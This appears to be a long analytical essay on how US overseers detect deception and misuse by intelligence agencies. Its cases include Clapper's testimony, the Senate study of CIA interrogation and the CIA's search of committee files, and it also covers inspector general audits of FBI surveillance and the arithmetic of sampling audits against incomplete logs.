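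At the time, the NSA was deliberately collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Wyden knew this because he sat on a committee that oversaw the agency. In a statement quoted in Common Dreams (2013), he said he had sent the question to Clapper's office a day in advance, and that he and his staff gave the office a chance to amend the answer afterwards. The answer was not publicly corrected until after Edward Snowden's disclosures that June. Clapper then wrote to Senator Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, that his answer had been "clearly erroneous" (CBS News, *Intel chief apologizes for "erroneous" answer on NSA data*).

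Wyden could not correct Clapper in public without exposing a classified program. Like Rockefeller in 2003, he could have exposed it on the Senate floor without being prosecuted.

Other senators on the committee were also in a position to act. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Clapper "Lie," and the Senate Intelligence Committee* points out that the whole committee let the false statement stand. The National Security Act requires each intelligence committee to alert its chamber to any intelligence matter that needs the chamber's attention, under procedures that protect secrets, but lets the committee judge which matters qualify.

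In an interview that June, Clapper said the question could not necessarily be answered with a simple yes or no. A truthful answer in an open hearing would have revealed a secret program. But he knew the question was coming and could have offered to answer it in the closed session that followed. Declining to answer in public might have hinted at the truth, but it would not have put a false statement on the record.

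Clapper's answer misled people who had no access to the program, including anyone who relied on the public hearing to learn what the NSA did. It did not deceive Wyden, who already knew about the program, though people often cite the exchange as an example of an official deceiving Congress. The exchange also shows how little an overseer can learn from questions alone. Wyden asked a broad question, gave notice of it, and pressed for a clear answer, but a senator who had not known about the program would have had no way to tell that "No, sir" was false, and little reason to press further.

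### Searching instead of asking

Overseers who can search an agency's files themselves depend less on asking the right question. Inspectors general come closest to this in the US system, because their staff can open many files on an agency's own computers. In principle, an inspector general's auditor could have found the phone-records program by looking at what the NSA stored, without an official describing it. The National Security Act gives members of the intelligence committees no comparable right. It entitles them to reports and to the material they request, so an agency's staff can still choose what to send.

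However, an auditor with an account on an agency's system can search only the compartments the auditor has been read in to, so a program like Stellar Wind could stay hidden from an auditor with otherwise full access. Overseers could compare the yearly list of compartments that Congress receives with the compartments an inspector general's staff can open, and ask about any that the staff cannot open. The law requires that the list go to the intelligence and appropriations committees and the leaders of both chambers, but it does not require agencies to give the list to their inspectors general.

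## The Senate's study of CIA interrogation

In 2009 the Senate intelligence committee began a study of the CIA's secret program for interrogating suspected terrorists. It searched the agency's files instead of asking questions about them. The CIA held at least 119 prisoners abroad between 2002 and 2008, and subjected at least 39 of them to what it called enhanced interrogation techniques. Interrogators slammed prisoners against walls, kept some awake for up to 180 hours, and used waterboarding, in which they poured water over a cloth on a bound prisoner's face so that he felt he was drowning. The committee's staff found that the CIA had misled the committee for years. The staff worked on a computer network that the CIA ran, and in the study's last year CIA employees searched the staff's files.

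### The inspector general's review

The CIA's own inspector general investigated the program before the Senate did. The agency's deputy director for operations told the inspector general's office about it in November 2002, by which time the CIA had held at least 22 prisoners at two sites and one had died. Two months later he passed on allegations that staff had used unauthorized techniques on the prisoner Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. Inspector General John Helgerson's office then began a review, which it completed in May 2004 as *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities*. His staff collected over 38,000 pages of documents and conducted more than 100 interviews, according to an appendix by his office.

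They also watched videotapes. Interrogators at one site had filmed their sessions on 92 tapes, 12 of which showed enhanced techniques. A CIA lawyer viewed the tapes in late 2002 and reported that the sessions followed the Justice Department's legal guidance and matched the written record. He worked for the office that had obtained that guidance, so he was partly checking his colleagues' work. In May 2003 the CIA Office of Inspector General compared the same tapes with logs and cables, the written reports that CIA sites sent to headquarters. Its staff counted 83 applications of water and saw that interrogators had poured large volumes continuously, but the Justice Department had approved a small, controlled amount. Eleven tapes were blank, and the recordings missed a 21-hour period that included two waterboard sessions.

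The CIA Office of Inspector General had less success in judging whether the techniques worked. In its review, the office credited the program with helping to identify terrorists and warning of plots, but cautioned that the effectiveness of particular techniques was hard to measure. The Senate committee later concluded that CIA staff had given the inspector general inaccurate information about effectiveness, and that the errors still stood in the declassified review. Helgerson's staff could see on the tapes how interrogators behaved, but they seem to have depended more on what CIA employees told them when judging results.

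The review led the CIA to suspend the techniques temporarily in mid-2004, after the inspector general recommended that it seek an updated legal opinion. But the agency's leaders resented the scrutiny. The deputy director for operations said the draft should have concluded that the program had "thwarted attacks and saved lives." In 2005 the CIA director, Porter Goss, asked the inspector general in writing not to begin further reviews of the program until the existing ones were complete. Because this was a request and not a formal halt, the law did not clearly require Goss to explain it to Congress.

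### The director investigates his inspector general

Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA when Stellar Wind began, became CIA director in 2006. The following year he ordered an inquiry into Helgerson's office, which the Los Angeles Times' *CIA inquiry targets its own watchdog* (2007) revealed that October. He assigned it to Robert Deitz, who had been his general counsel at the NSA. Helgerson's critics said that he second-guessed decisions and that his long investigations forced officers to hire lawyers, according to the ABA Journal's *CIA Investigator Investigated*. Frederick Hitz, a former CIA inspector general, thought it was a conflict of interest for the agency to review its own watchdog.

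Hayden said that reports about Helgerson's conduct had "raised questions in my mind" (Mazzetti, *C.I.A. Chief Defends Review on Agency's Inspector General*). A CIA spokesman called the inquiry a "straightforward management review" (Los Angeles Times, *Lawmakers criticize CIA inquiry*). Senator Ron Wyden asked the Director of National Intelligence to stop it. Wyden noted with approval that Kit Bond, the committee's senior Republican, was also concerned (*Wyden Speaks on Senate Floor About CIA Inspector General Investigation*, 2007).

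The inquiry went ahead. In February 2008 Hayden created a "quality control officer" to oversee Helgerson's investigative methods, along with an ombudsman, according to an editorial in the Las Vegas Sun. Someone outside an inspector general's office should be able to look into complaints that it is slow or unfair, but Hayden was a poor choice because he was defending the program Helgerson had criticized.

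### The destroyed tapes

On December 6, 2007, the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had destroyed tapes of its early interrogations. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee from 2009, said in a Senate speech that CIA personnel destroyed the tapes in 2005 over the objections of the White House counsel and the Director of National Intelligence (*CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*, 2014). CIA emails later showed that the personnel did this shortly after agency lawyers raised concerns that Congress might find out about the tapes.

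Hayden testified to the committee within days and said that destroying the tapes was acceptable partly because Congress had never asked to see them. Feinstein (2014) pointed out in *Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* that the committee had not known the tapes existed.

Hayden also said that the cables were a "more than adequate representation" of the tapes, and offered to let the committee read them. Two staff members from each party took up the offer. By early 2009 they had compiled a summary, which described brutal, round-the-clock interrogations that bore little resemblance to Hayden's testimony. The cables were also incomplete. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted in its *CIA Torture Report* that one account of waterboarding Abu Zubaydah, the CIA's first prisoner, appeared in emails but in no cable. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate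 the whole program.

### Six million pages on the CIA's network

The committee wanted the CIA to send documents to the committee's offices, as agencies had done in earlier investigations. It wanted them unredacted, with the true names of officers and the locations of secret prisons, and told the CIA that it would issue a subpoena to get them. As a compromise, the CIA's new director, Leon Panetta, offered to let committee staff read everything, but only at a CIA facility in northern Virginia, on a system called the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network (RDINet).

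The CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2015) describes the system most fully. The CIA owned the equipment and employed the people who ran it. Its contractors read each document several times before releasing it to a database that committee staff could search. The Democratic majority's staff and the Republican minority's staff each had their own shared drive for notes and drafts. At every login, users clicked through a warning that the CIA might monitor the system and that they had "no expectation of privacy."

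The rules for the CIA's own access were less clear. On June 2, 2009, the committee's leaders asked for a separate network drive that no CIA staff except technicians could enter. The technicians were not to copy or share what they found there. Panetta replied two days later that other CIA staff would also need access to load, organize and redact documents. Neither side signed a final agreement. The CIA found it easier to share documents on a common network than to build a separate one, so only access permissions separated the committee's drives from the rest of the system. CIA administrators could see all of it, and the agency's counterintelligence staff monitored the committee's drives as they did any other CIA system.

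In 2010 the committee's staff noticed that documents they had been reading were missing. They had received millions of pages without an index, so they had no list to check for missing files. Feinstein said that CIA personnel at the facility first denied removing anything, then blamed contractors, then said the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied. She counted about 870 documents or pages removed in February and about 50 in May. The accountability board's report counts 926 documents and dates the whole removal to May. According to the board, the documents had been released by mistake before being screened for executive privilege, the president's claim to keep certain communications from Congress. The CIA returned most of them after a White House review. It apologized, and the White House counsel promised that nobody would remove documents this way again.

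In his 2014 speech *SSCI Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program*, Senator Mark Udall of Colorado said the White House withheld from the committee about 9,400 documents that the CIA had considered relevant, without formally claiming executive privilege. The CIA could not produce some emails because of its retention policies, though committee staff sometimes recovered the text from replies.

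The committee's staff conducted no interviews of its own. In August 2009 the attorney general expanded a criminal investigation of the tapes' destruction to cover the treatment of prisoners, and the Justice Department would not coordinate it with the committee's work. Anything CIA officers told the committee might have increased their legal risk, and the CIA would not order its employees to take part. Bond withdrew the Republican staff from the study for the same reason. The remaining staff relied on records of earlier interviews by the inspector general and the CIA's oral history program, including interviews with former director George Tenet and the agency's top lawyers. The inspector general had questioned these people while the program was running, which preserved testimony that the committee could no longer collect.

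### What the records contradicted

The Senate Intelligence Committee approved the study on December 13, 2012, by 9 votes to 6. The full text is more than 6,700 pages long and remains classified. The public version, *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), contains a summary of about 500 pages and 20 findings, which Reuters' *U.S. Senate report on CIA practices* reproduces. Several findings concern the CIA's dealings with its overseers.

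The CIA first briefed the Senate committee's leaders on its interrogation techniques in September 2002, after interrogators had already used them. When the chairman, Bob Graham, asked for more information, CIA officials did not respond, and noted internally that he would leave the committee in January. The CIA did not brief the other members until September 6, 2006, a few hours before President Bush publicly announced the program. By then, 117 of the 119 known prisoners had entered CIA custody.

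Feinstein recalled that when Hayden did brief the full committee, he mentioned a "tummy slap" and presented the techniques as minimally harmful. He later told foreign ambassadors that every committee member was "fully briefed" and that this was "America's program," although several senators had written to him with concerns. The CIA also told the committee that it had held fewer than 100 prisoners, but the committee's staff counted 119 from the agency's records.

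The study's most detailed check was of the CIA's claim that the program had saved lives. The CIA had defended the techniques by listing plots stopped and terrorists captured with intelligence that it said it could not have obtained any other way. The committee's staff took 20 of the most prominent examples and traced when and from whom the CIA had received each piece of information. They judged every example wrong in some fundamental respect. In some cases, nothing a prisoner revealed during or after the techniques had any connection to the success. In others, the CIA had already learned the same thing from another source, or the prisoner had disclosed it before interrogators used the techniques. Some of the plots were not feasible. The committee did not conclude that prisoners had provided no useful intelligence. Feinstein stressed this because critics had accused the committee of making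 that claim.

These were largely questions about dates and sources, which cables written at the time can answer better than officials' memories. An example from 2005 shows why earlier reviews had failed. After the inspector general called for an assessment of each technique, the CIA asked two outsiders to review the program. One wrote that the review was "heavily reliant" on the willingness of the staff who ran the program to supply the facts, but declared the program a "great success." The other concluded that there was no objective way to tell whether it had worked.

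### The objections

The committee sent the study to the executive branch and asked for comments by February 15, 2013. The CIA replied on June 27. It accepted some findings and disputed others, and still maintained that the interrogations had produced unique intelligence that saved lives. Committee staff met with agency representatives to go through the response. Feinstein had told the staff to fix any errors, and they corrected one bullet point that did not affect the conclusions.

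The CIA's own employees had examined the same documents and reached different conclusions, which weakened the agency's defense. In 2009 Panetta had ordered summaries of the records that the CIA was giving the committee. According to Udall, CIA staff found in these drafts, which became known as the Panetta review, that the agency had repeatedly given Congress, the president and the public inaccurate information about how well the techniques worked. John Brennan, the CIA director from 2013, played down the summaries as incomplete drafts. The public knows their contents mainly from senators who supported the study. But Stephen Preston, the CIA's general counsel at the time, also told Udall in writing that the agency had given the committee inaccurate information.

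Six Republican senators signed views dissenting from the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). They argued that the CIA had tried to keep Congress informed of its activities. Senator Susan Collins, another Republican on the committee, criticized the study's methods but concluded from it that some prisoners had been tortured.

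The lack of interviews limits the study, because documents can show that a briefing was false but are weaker evidence of whether the briefer knew it. By Feinstein's account, the legal obstacle to interviews lasted until the study was largely complete, and the committee did not reopen its work to conduct them. After Bond's withdrawal, only the majority's staff went through the records, which made it easier for Republicans to dismiss the result as partisan. On the 20 examples, however, the critics' best reply would have been a document showing that the techniques had produced the intelligence in question, and the CIA, which controlled the records, had six months to find one.

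### The search of the committee's drives

Sometime in 2010, the committee's staff had found drafts of the Panetta review on RDINet and saved copies on their drive. They later lost access to most of the originals. After the CIA sent its response in 2013, the staff took part of a printed copy to a safe in the Senate. Under the 2009 letters, the CIA was to review documents before they left the facility, but the staff removed the sensitive names themselves instead. Feinstein defended this by saying that the CIA had already destroyed tapes and withdrawn documents. In late 2013 she asked the CIA for the complete review, and the agency refused in early January 2014.

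CIA officials suspected that the staff already had it. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014), which the agency released only in 2023, describes what happened next. Between January 9 and 12, two CIA lawyers had three technicians use their administrator rights to open the majority staff's shared drive three times, and they found the documents there. The lawyers also asked the team that monitored the network to examine what the staff had done with the documents, and told the team that Brennan had ordered it. The inspector general found no evidence that he had.

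Brennan learned of the monitoring team's work on January 14 and ordered everyone to stop. The next day he told Feinstein and Saxby Chambliss, by then the committee's senior Republican, about the search and proposed a joint forensic investigation. Feinstein declined and objected to any further investigation by the CIA. The agency's Office of Security investigated anyway, running a keyword search through all of the majority staff's emails on RDINet and reading some of them. *Summary of Report* (2014), the one-page public version of the CIA Office of Inspector General's report, says the Office of Security had not known of Brennan's order. The accountability board later found that the official in charge had known of the order but thought it covered only the joint investigation.

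On February 7 the CIA's acting general counsel sent the Justice Department a crimes report, the formal notice an intelligence agency uses to refer a possible crime. He reported that Senate staff might have exploited a software flaw to obtain the Panetta review. The inspector general found no factual basis for the allegation. The acting general counsel had been chief lawyer for the unit that ran the interrogation program, and his name appeared more than 1,600 times in the study. Feinstein called the crimes report a potential effort to intimidate her staff.

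The inspector general had referred the CIA employees to the Justice Department for possible violations of wiretapping and computer intrusion laws. In July 2014 the department declined to open a criminal investigation of either side.

Feinstein first tried to settle the matter privately, sending Brennan 12 questions on January 23. He did not answer, so on March 11 she described the search on the Senate floor. Roll Call (2014) reported the same day that Brennan denied the CIA had spied on the committee. He had already dismissed what he called "spurious allegations about CIA actions," although Feinstein recalled that he had used the word "search" himself in January. He apologized to Feinstein and Chambliss in late July, after the inspector general had finished. According to Udall, Brennan had still not answered the committee's questions by December.

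### Two verdicts on the same search

Brennan convened the accountability board in August 2014 to decide whether the five employees deserved discipline. Its members disagreed with the inspector general on nearly every point.

| Question | Inspector general | Accountability board |
|---|---|---|
| Had the CIA agreed to stay out of the committee's drives? | Yes, except to administer the network | No clear agreement existed, especially for a suspected security breach |
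| Did the five employees act improperly? | Yes | No, they acted reasonably, and none deserved discipline |
| Were the three technicians candid with investigators? | No | The evidence did not show otherwise, partly because investigators kept poor records of the interviews |
| Who supplied the facts behind the crimes report? | The two lawyers, whose information was inaccurate | The Office of Security's own analysts |
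| What did CIA staff do with the committee's emails? | Searched all of the majority staff's emails and read some | Inappropriately read five, none about matters of substance |

The board had some good arguments. CIA technicians had often searched the committee's side of the network for particular documents, sometimes at the request of committee staff. The lawyer who requested the monitoring data told the team to look only at the folder with the disputed files and warned that this was not a "fishing expedition." The board also defended the decision to check before accusing the Senate of a security breach, arguing that a false accusation would have embarrassed the agency. It attributed the reading of emails to miscommunication.

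The two sides still disagree about how Senate staff obtained the Panetta review. Feinstein said they found it with the search tool the CIA provided, among documents the agency had given them. According to the board, a flaw in the tool, which the CIA did not fix until April 2013, let Senate staff reach protected CIA files. Both accounts could be true if the staff took whatever the faulty tool returned. However, one CIA contractor told investigators that somebody had gone directly to a restricted folder and copied its contents. The inspector general did not examine the staff's conduct, and nobody independent of both sides has settled the question.

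On the main issue, the inspector general's reading is more persuasive. The committee's 2009 letter had asked that technicians not share what they saw on its drive, and Panetta's reply had sought access to handle documents, not to investigate the staff. The CIA had also acknowledged in a court filing that the work on these computers was "the property of the Committee," according to *Wyden Statement on CIA Search of Computers Used by Senate Intelligence Committee* (Wyden, 2014). And the CIA could have asked the committee whether it had the document, without accusing anyone. Benjamin Wittes, a legal commentator who had stayed out of the dispute until the inspector general's summary appeared, called the summary "a very upsetting read" in *On the CIA Inspector General's Findings* (Wittes, 2014).

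The CIA ran the network, investigated the suspected breach, reported the committee's staff to prosecutors and decided whether to punish its own employees. The inspector general was the only check inside the agency, and the board overruled him. Udall complained that only two of the committee's staff could read the inspector general's full report.

The board recommended that the CIA sign written agreements before sharing a network with another branch of government, review such arrangements every quarter, and avoid giving one officer both operational control and oversight. These steps would have clarified the rules, but CIA administrators would still have had the rights they used in the January 2014 search. Feinstein argued that the CIA could not have removed documents if the committee had worked in the Senate. In that case, the CIA could not have carried out the search either.

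But the CIA had a serious reason to keep the files, which identified its sources and the foreign governments that had helped it, and the committee might never have seen them unredacted on other terms. Still, the CIA could have kept its records on its own network while the committee's staff wrote their notes and emails on Senate-run computers in the same building.

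## Audits of files, searches and logs

Senate staff spent years reading the CIA's records of a single program. Overseers seldom have that much time, so they usually look for unreported misuse by checking a sample. An auditor gets a list of everything the agency did under some power, such as every search it ran in a year, picks some of the items, and checks whether each one followed the rules. The auditor then compares the number of breaches with the number the agency reported. If the sample contains more breaches than one would expect from the agency's reports, the agency is either overlooking breaches or concealing them.

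The agency being audited supplies the list of items to check, keeps the file on each one, and often has its own interpretation of the rules. The Justice Department's inspector general has had trouble with all three while auditing the FBI.

### Letters and wiretap applications

A national security letter is a written demand for customer records that the FBI can send to a phone company, bank or credit agency without a judge's approval. Congress loosened the conditions for using them after the attacks of September 11, and the FBI's requests rose from about 8,500 in 2000 to about 47,000 in 2005. Congress then told the inspector general to audit the FBI's use of the letters.

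The inspector general's staff examined 77 investigation files in four field offices. The files held 293 letters from 2003 to 2005. In March 2007 the staff reported 22 possible violations, in 17 of the files, that the FBI had neither noticed nor reported. The whole bureau had reported 26 over the same three years. The inspector general saw no reason to think that the four offices were unusually careless.

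The auditors also used the files to check the central database that the department used for its reports to Congress. The files held 17 percent more letters than the database recorded, so Congress had been getting totals that were too low. The auditors could discover this only because the FBI kept records of the letters in two places.

One counterterrorism unit had bypassed national security letters by sending phone companies more than 700 emergency requests. Many promised subpoenas that nobody had asked prosecutors to prepare, and often there was no emergency. After the audit, the FBI banned these requests, created an Office of Integrity and Compliance, and built a system that automatically produces and counts the letters.

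The inspector general's best-known audit of the FBI examined four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, which the surveillance court approved between October 2016 and June 2017. The inspector general's staff read more than a million documents, interviewed more than 100 people, and reported in December 2019 that the applications contained at least 17 significant errors and omissions. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had earlier been an approved contact of the CIA. An FBI lawyer had altered an email to indicate that Page had not been a CIA source, and later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

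As a safeguard, FBI rules already required agents to keep a file for every application, with a document supporting each factual statement. A reviewer can use such a file to check that a statement has a source, but not to find what the agent left out. The omissions about Page mattered most, and the investigators found them by reading far beyond the file.

An inquiry into one controversial case could not show whether such errors were common, so the inspector general's staff sampled 29 other applications from about 700 that eight field offices had submitted over five years. They compared every factual statement with the supporting file. Axios' *DOJ watchdog finds flaws in FISA process beyond Carter Page application* (2020) reported that the FBI could not find the files for four of the applications. In all 25 others, the auditors found statements that the file contradicted or did not support,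 an average of about 20 per application.

The Justice Department and the FBI then reviewed the 29 applications themselves. They told the surveillance court they had found 209 errors and considered only four material, meaning capable of affecting the judge's decision. This is a fair defense, since a wrong date rarely changes whether a wiretap is justified. But nobody can say whether the errors were material where the file is missing. In the final report, in September 2021, the inspector general counted more than 400 failures to follow the file procedure in the 29 applications. Out of more than 7,000 applications approved since 2015, at least 183 had files that were missing, destroyed or incomplete.

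The FBI had already been checking the accuracy of its applications, with help from Justice Department lawyers. Those reviews had found about 390 problems in 39 of 42 applications. They probably understated the problem, because reviewers told field offices in advance which applications they would examine, which gave agents time to tidy their files. Nobody had used the results to check whether the procedure was failing. After the Page report, the FBI rewrote its forms and training, and in August 2020 Attorney General William Barr authorized a new office of internal auditors.

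### Breaches that agencies report themselves

Without audits, overseers learn mainly about breaches that someone chose to report. In August 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures, Senator Charles Grassley asked the NSA's inspector general, George Ellard, how often employees had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems. Ellard replied in September that his office had substantiated 12 cases since the start of 2003. Most involved employees who had spied on partners, former partners or acquaintances.

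How the cases came to light matters more than their number. One employee listened to the phone calls of foreign women for about five years. The agency found out when one of the women told another government worker that she suspected him of listening. A member of the military searched for six email addresses of an American former girlfriend on his first day with access to the system. A routine audit of searches found this four days later. Several other employees confessed, some during the lie-detector tests that the agency requires. Some resigned or retired before the agency could discipline them.

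Twelve cases in a decade, at an agency with tens of thousands of employees, could mean that such misuse was rare or that the NSA rarely noticed it. The letter contains some evidence for both. An audit caught the soldier quickly, but a chance remark exposed the man who had eavesdropped for years. The count would not include an employee who kept quiet and passed the lie-detector test.

The NSA's controls on searches remained incomplete for years afterwards. Its inspector general later found that the agency had not finished building a system to prevent improper searches for information about Americans, according to *Declassified Report Reveals NSA Broke Surveillance Rules*, an article by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight.

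An agency can also mislead its overseers because it misunderstands its own systems. The surveillance court let the NSA search its phone-records database only for numbers that the agency had specific reasons to link to terrorism. But from the start of the court's supervision in 2006, the NSA compared each day's incoming records with an "alert list" of numbers. In January 2009 the list held 17,835 numbers, and only 1,935 of them had met the court's standard. The NSA had told the court in its reports that all of them did.

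Justice Department lawyers noticed the discrepancy that month, during a briefing at the agency, and notified the court. By then the court had renewed the program every few months for almost three years on the basis of a false description. Judge Reggie Walton wrote in March that the court's privacy rules had "never functioned effectively." The NSA explained that no single person there had fully understood how the system worked. Walton made the agency seek the court's approval for each number it wanted to search, and the court kept this requirement until September.

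The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026) found that the FBI still relies on its own staff to report breaches of the rules on assessments. These are preliminary inquiries that agents may open without evidence that anyone has committed a crime. The FBI acknowledged that self-reporting probably undercounts breaches but had not examined whether other tools could find more. Justice Department lawyers audit a sample of each field office's national security assessments only about once every four years.

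### The FBI's searches of Section 702 data

Overseers have audited the FBI's searches of Section 702 data more intensively than almost any other surveillance activity. The FBI receives part of this data, which covered about 3.7 percent of targets in 2024. FBI staff can search it for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. Each search must aim to retrieve foreign intelligence, be based on specific facts that make it reasonably likely to succeed, and be narrow enough to avoid pulling in much else. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division check the searches and must report violations to the surveillance court and Congress. The history and figures that follow come mainly from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025).

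The division's audits found no significant problems in the first years after 2008, but from about 2016 the number of improper searches rose sharply. Many came from a tool that ran a long list of search terms under a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of violations. In 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's search procedures, as carried out, violated both the statute and the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. Unlike the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center, the FBI did not require its staff to write down why a search for an American was justified, which made its searches harder to audit.

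In 2019 the FBI began requiring staff to justify their searches, but they could pick a reason from a menu. Auditors continued to find serious violations, including searches for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, people suspected of taking part in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and members of Congress.

Part of the trouble was that the FBI and its auditors disagreed about the standard for searches. In 2022 the inspector general reported that a senior official in the division blamed the FBI's broad searching on a fundamental misunderstanding of the standard, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's summary, *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements* (2022). These disputes and poor communication substantially delayed reports of breaches to the surveillance court.

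The largest fall in searches followed two simple changes the FBI made in 2021. Until then, its systems searched Section 702 data automatically unless the user opted out, and many improper searches came from people who did not know they were searching it. The FBI made users opt in instead, and required a lawyer's approval for searches that used 100 or more terms at once. The table shows the number of FBI searches for Americans in each year ending in November.

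| Year ending November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

One investigation of foreign hackers accounted for most of the increase in 2021. The last figure comes from an FBI letter to Congress, reported in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

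In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years and tightened the rules. An FBI supervisor or lawyer had to approve every search for an American in advance, and the Justice Department had to audit every such search within 180 days. The inspector general's 2025 review covers the first year under the new rules. The department examined about 9,089 searches that the FBI had labeled as searches for Americans and found that 127 broke the rules, a compliance rate of 98.6 percent.

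Sixty-eight of the 127 searches did not meet the legal standard. Of these, 37 contained typing errors, 13 omitted limits that should have narrowed the search, and 18 were not supported by enough facts. Most of the rest lacked a required approval. The inspector general concluded that the widespread improper searching of a few years earlier appeared to have stopped, but declined to predict from one year's results that it would not return.

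Three field offices had reported four other improper searches themselves. Staff who know auditors will read every search have less reason to report their own mistakes, so the gap between 127 and 4 does not prove concealment. But an overseer who saw only the self-reports would have missed the 127 that auditors found.

The full audit covered only searches that FBI staff had labeled as being for Americans. To find mislabeled searches, the division also sampled those labeled as not being for Americans. It reviewed more than 11,000 and found that 66, or 0.6 percent, were for Americans. One user, who was following outdated guidance, had run 37 of the 66. Most of the mislabeled searches had not received the required approval. In an earlier case, an employee had deliberately labeled a search for an American as foreign to see the results without writing a justification.

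This much auditing may also discourage legitimate searches. FBI staff told the inspector general that some colleagues suffered from "audit fatigue" and spoke of "FISA jail," meaning the penalties for improper searches under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Some officials feared that the bureau was missing threats because its staff searched too little. None of the interviewed employees who ran searches said they were reluctant themselves, and nobody has studied why the number of searches fell. The penalties were mild in practice. The FBI found negligence in six of the more than 800 matters it decided between June 2023 and November 2024, and each of those employees lost access until they completed more training.

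### Searches that left no record

The 98.6 percent figure depends on the FBI's logs. The division's lawyers cannot open the FBI's search systems, so the bureau sends them logs every week. The inspector general relied on the division's judgments and did not examine individual searches. If the FBI's system failed to record a search, neither the division nor the inspector general could count it.

The FBI's main system had a filter that let users pick a person from a list of those in contact with a surveillance target and read that person's communications. In August 2024 the Justice Department's National Security Division learned of the filter and suspected that each use counted as a new search. Its lawyers had already found other features that broke the rules when they visited FBI offices and watched staff work. The division promptly notified the surveillance court, and after months of study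 it concluded that the filter did run searches, probably including searches for Americans. The system had not recorded these searches, so nobody had approved them, justified them in writing or audited them.

The division had the FBI switch the filter off in early 2025, and let the FBI turn it back on later that year once the system recorded each use and asked for the usual approvals. The division judged that most of the unrecorded searches had probably been proper, because each one narrowed a search that had itself required a justification. That argument is reasonable, but the division could not test it without records.

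The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from a policy institute that campaigns for a warrant requirement, argues that the reported numbers of searches and the improvement in compliance are therefore unreliable. It is clearly right about the number of searches, since the official count for 2024 leaves out an unknown number. The compliance rate is still useful evidence about the searches that the system recorded, but not about the others.

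The problem returned in 2026, when the surveillance court approved another year of collection on March 17 but objected to other filtering tools used by the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the court treated narrowing results to one American's communications as a search for an American and ordered the agencies to rebuild the tools. An unclassified government summary said only that the tools "could present deficiencies." The Justice Department decided to appeal, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026).

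The opinion remains secret, so the public cannot tell how serious the breaches were. In a letter to other senators, Wyden (2026) wrote that it describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights, and he put the details in a classified letter to them. He also reported that searches in the category that includes politicians, activists and journalists more than tripled in 2025, and that the FBI had refused to explain why. The rise might reflect misuse, a few large investigations or a change in labeling, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

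The law requires the FBI's deputy director to personally approve searches for political figures and journalists. The inspector general recommended that the bureau also record the requests the deputy director rejects, and suggested that a spreadsheet would be enough. The FBI refused, saying this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy. An auditor who sees only the approved requests cannot tell whether the deputy director ever rejects one.

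The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked the administration to release the court's 2026 opinion by May 15, before the Senate voted on renewing Section 702, but it did not. The administration had published the previous annual ruling, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), 178 days after the judge signed it. The 180-day limit for releasing the 2026 opinion passed on September 13, and EPIC sued for it on November 24. Rijo (2026), in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*, reported that the intelligence director's office had agreed in October to fast-track the group's request and then stopped answering. Meanwhile, Congress was debating whether to restore the law, which had lapsed in June, and only people with access to classified information could read the court's latest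 judgment on how agencies had followed it.

### What a sample can catch

Arithmetic shows why unrecorded activity damages an audit more than a small sample does. Suppose administrators with privileged access opened 10,000 sessions on a computer system in a year, 100 of them improper. An auditor picks 300 sessions at random from the log. Let *p* be the share of logged sessions that are improper and *n* the number the auditor picks.

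The chance that any one pick is proper is 1 − *p*. The chance that all *n* picks are proper is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of catching at least one improper session is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 300, the chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The formula treats each pick as independent, so it slightly understates the chance when the auditor never picks the same session twice.

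If half of the improper sessions never reach the log, it holds 9,950 sessions, of which 50 are improper. Then *p* falls to about 0.005, and the chance of catching at least one improper session falls to about 78 percent. The table extends the example.

| Improper sessions in the log | Chance that a sample of 300 catches at least one | Sample needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | About 300 |
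| 50 | 78% | About 600 |
| 10 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0 | 0% | No sample is large enough |

A larger sample can make up for some missing log entries, but the auditor's work grows quickly. If all the improper sessions are missing, an auditor could read the entire log and find nothing. Control of the log therefore matters more than the size of the sample, especially in audits of administrators, who may be able to delete the entries an auditor needs.

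Missing entries also distort the auditor's estimate of misuse. With a complete log, a sample of 300 sessions would contain three improper ones on average, and the auditor would correctly estimate about 100 in the whole year. If half of the improper sessions were missing from the log, the estimate would drop to about 50, and compliance would seem to have improved.

Even with a perfect log, if auditors recognize only half of the improper sessions they read, the chance of catching at least one is again about 78 percent. This is why the long dispute between the FBI and the Justice Department over the search standard mattered.

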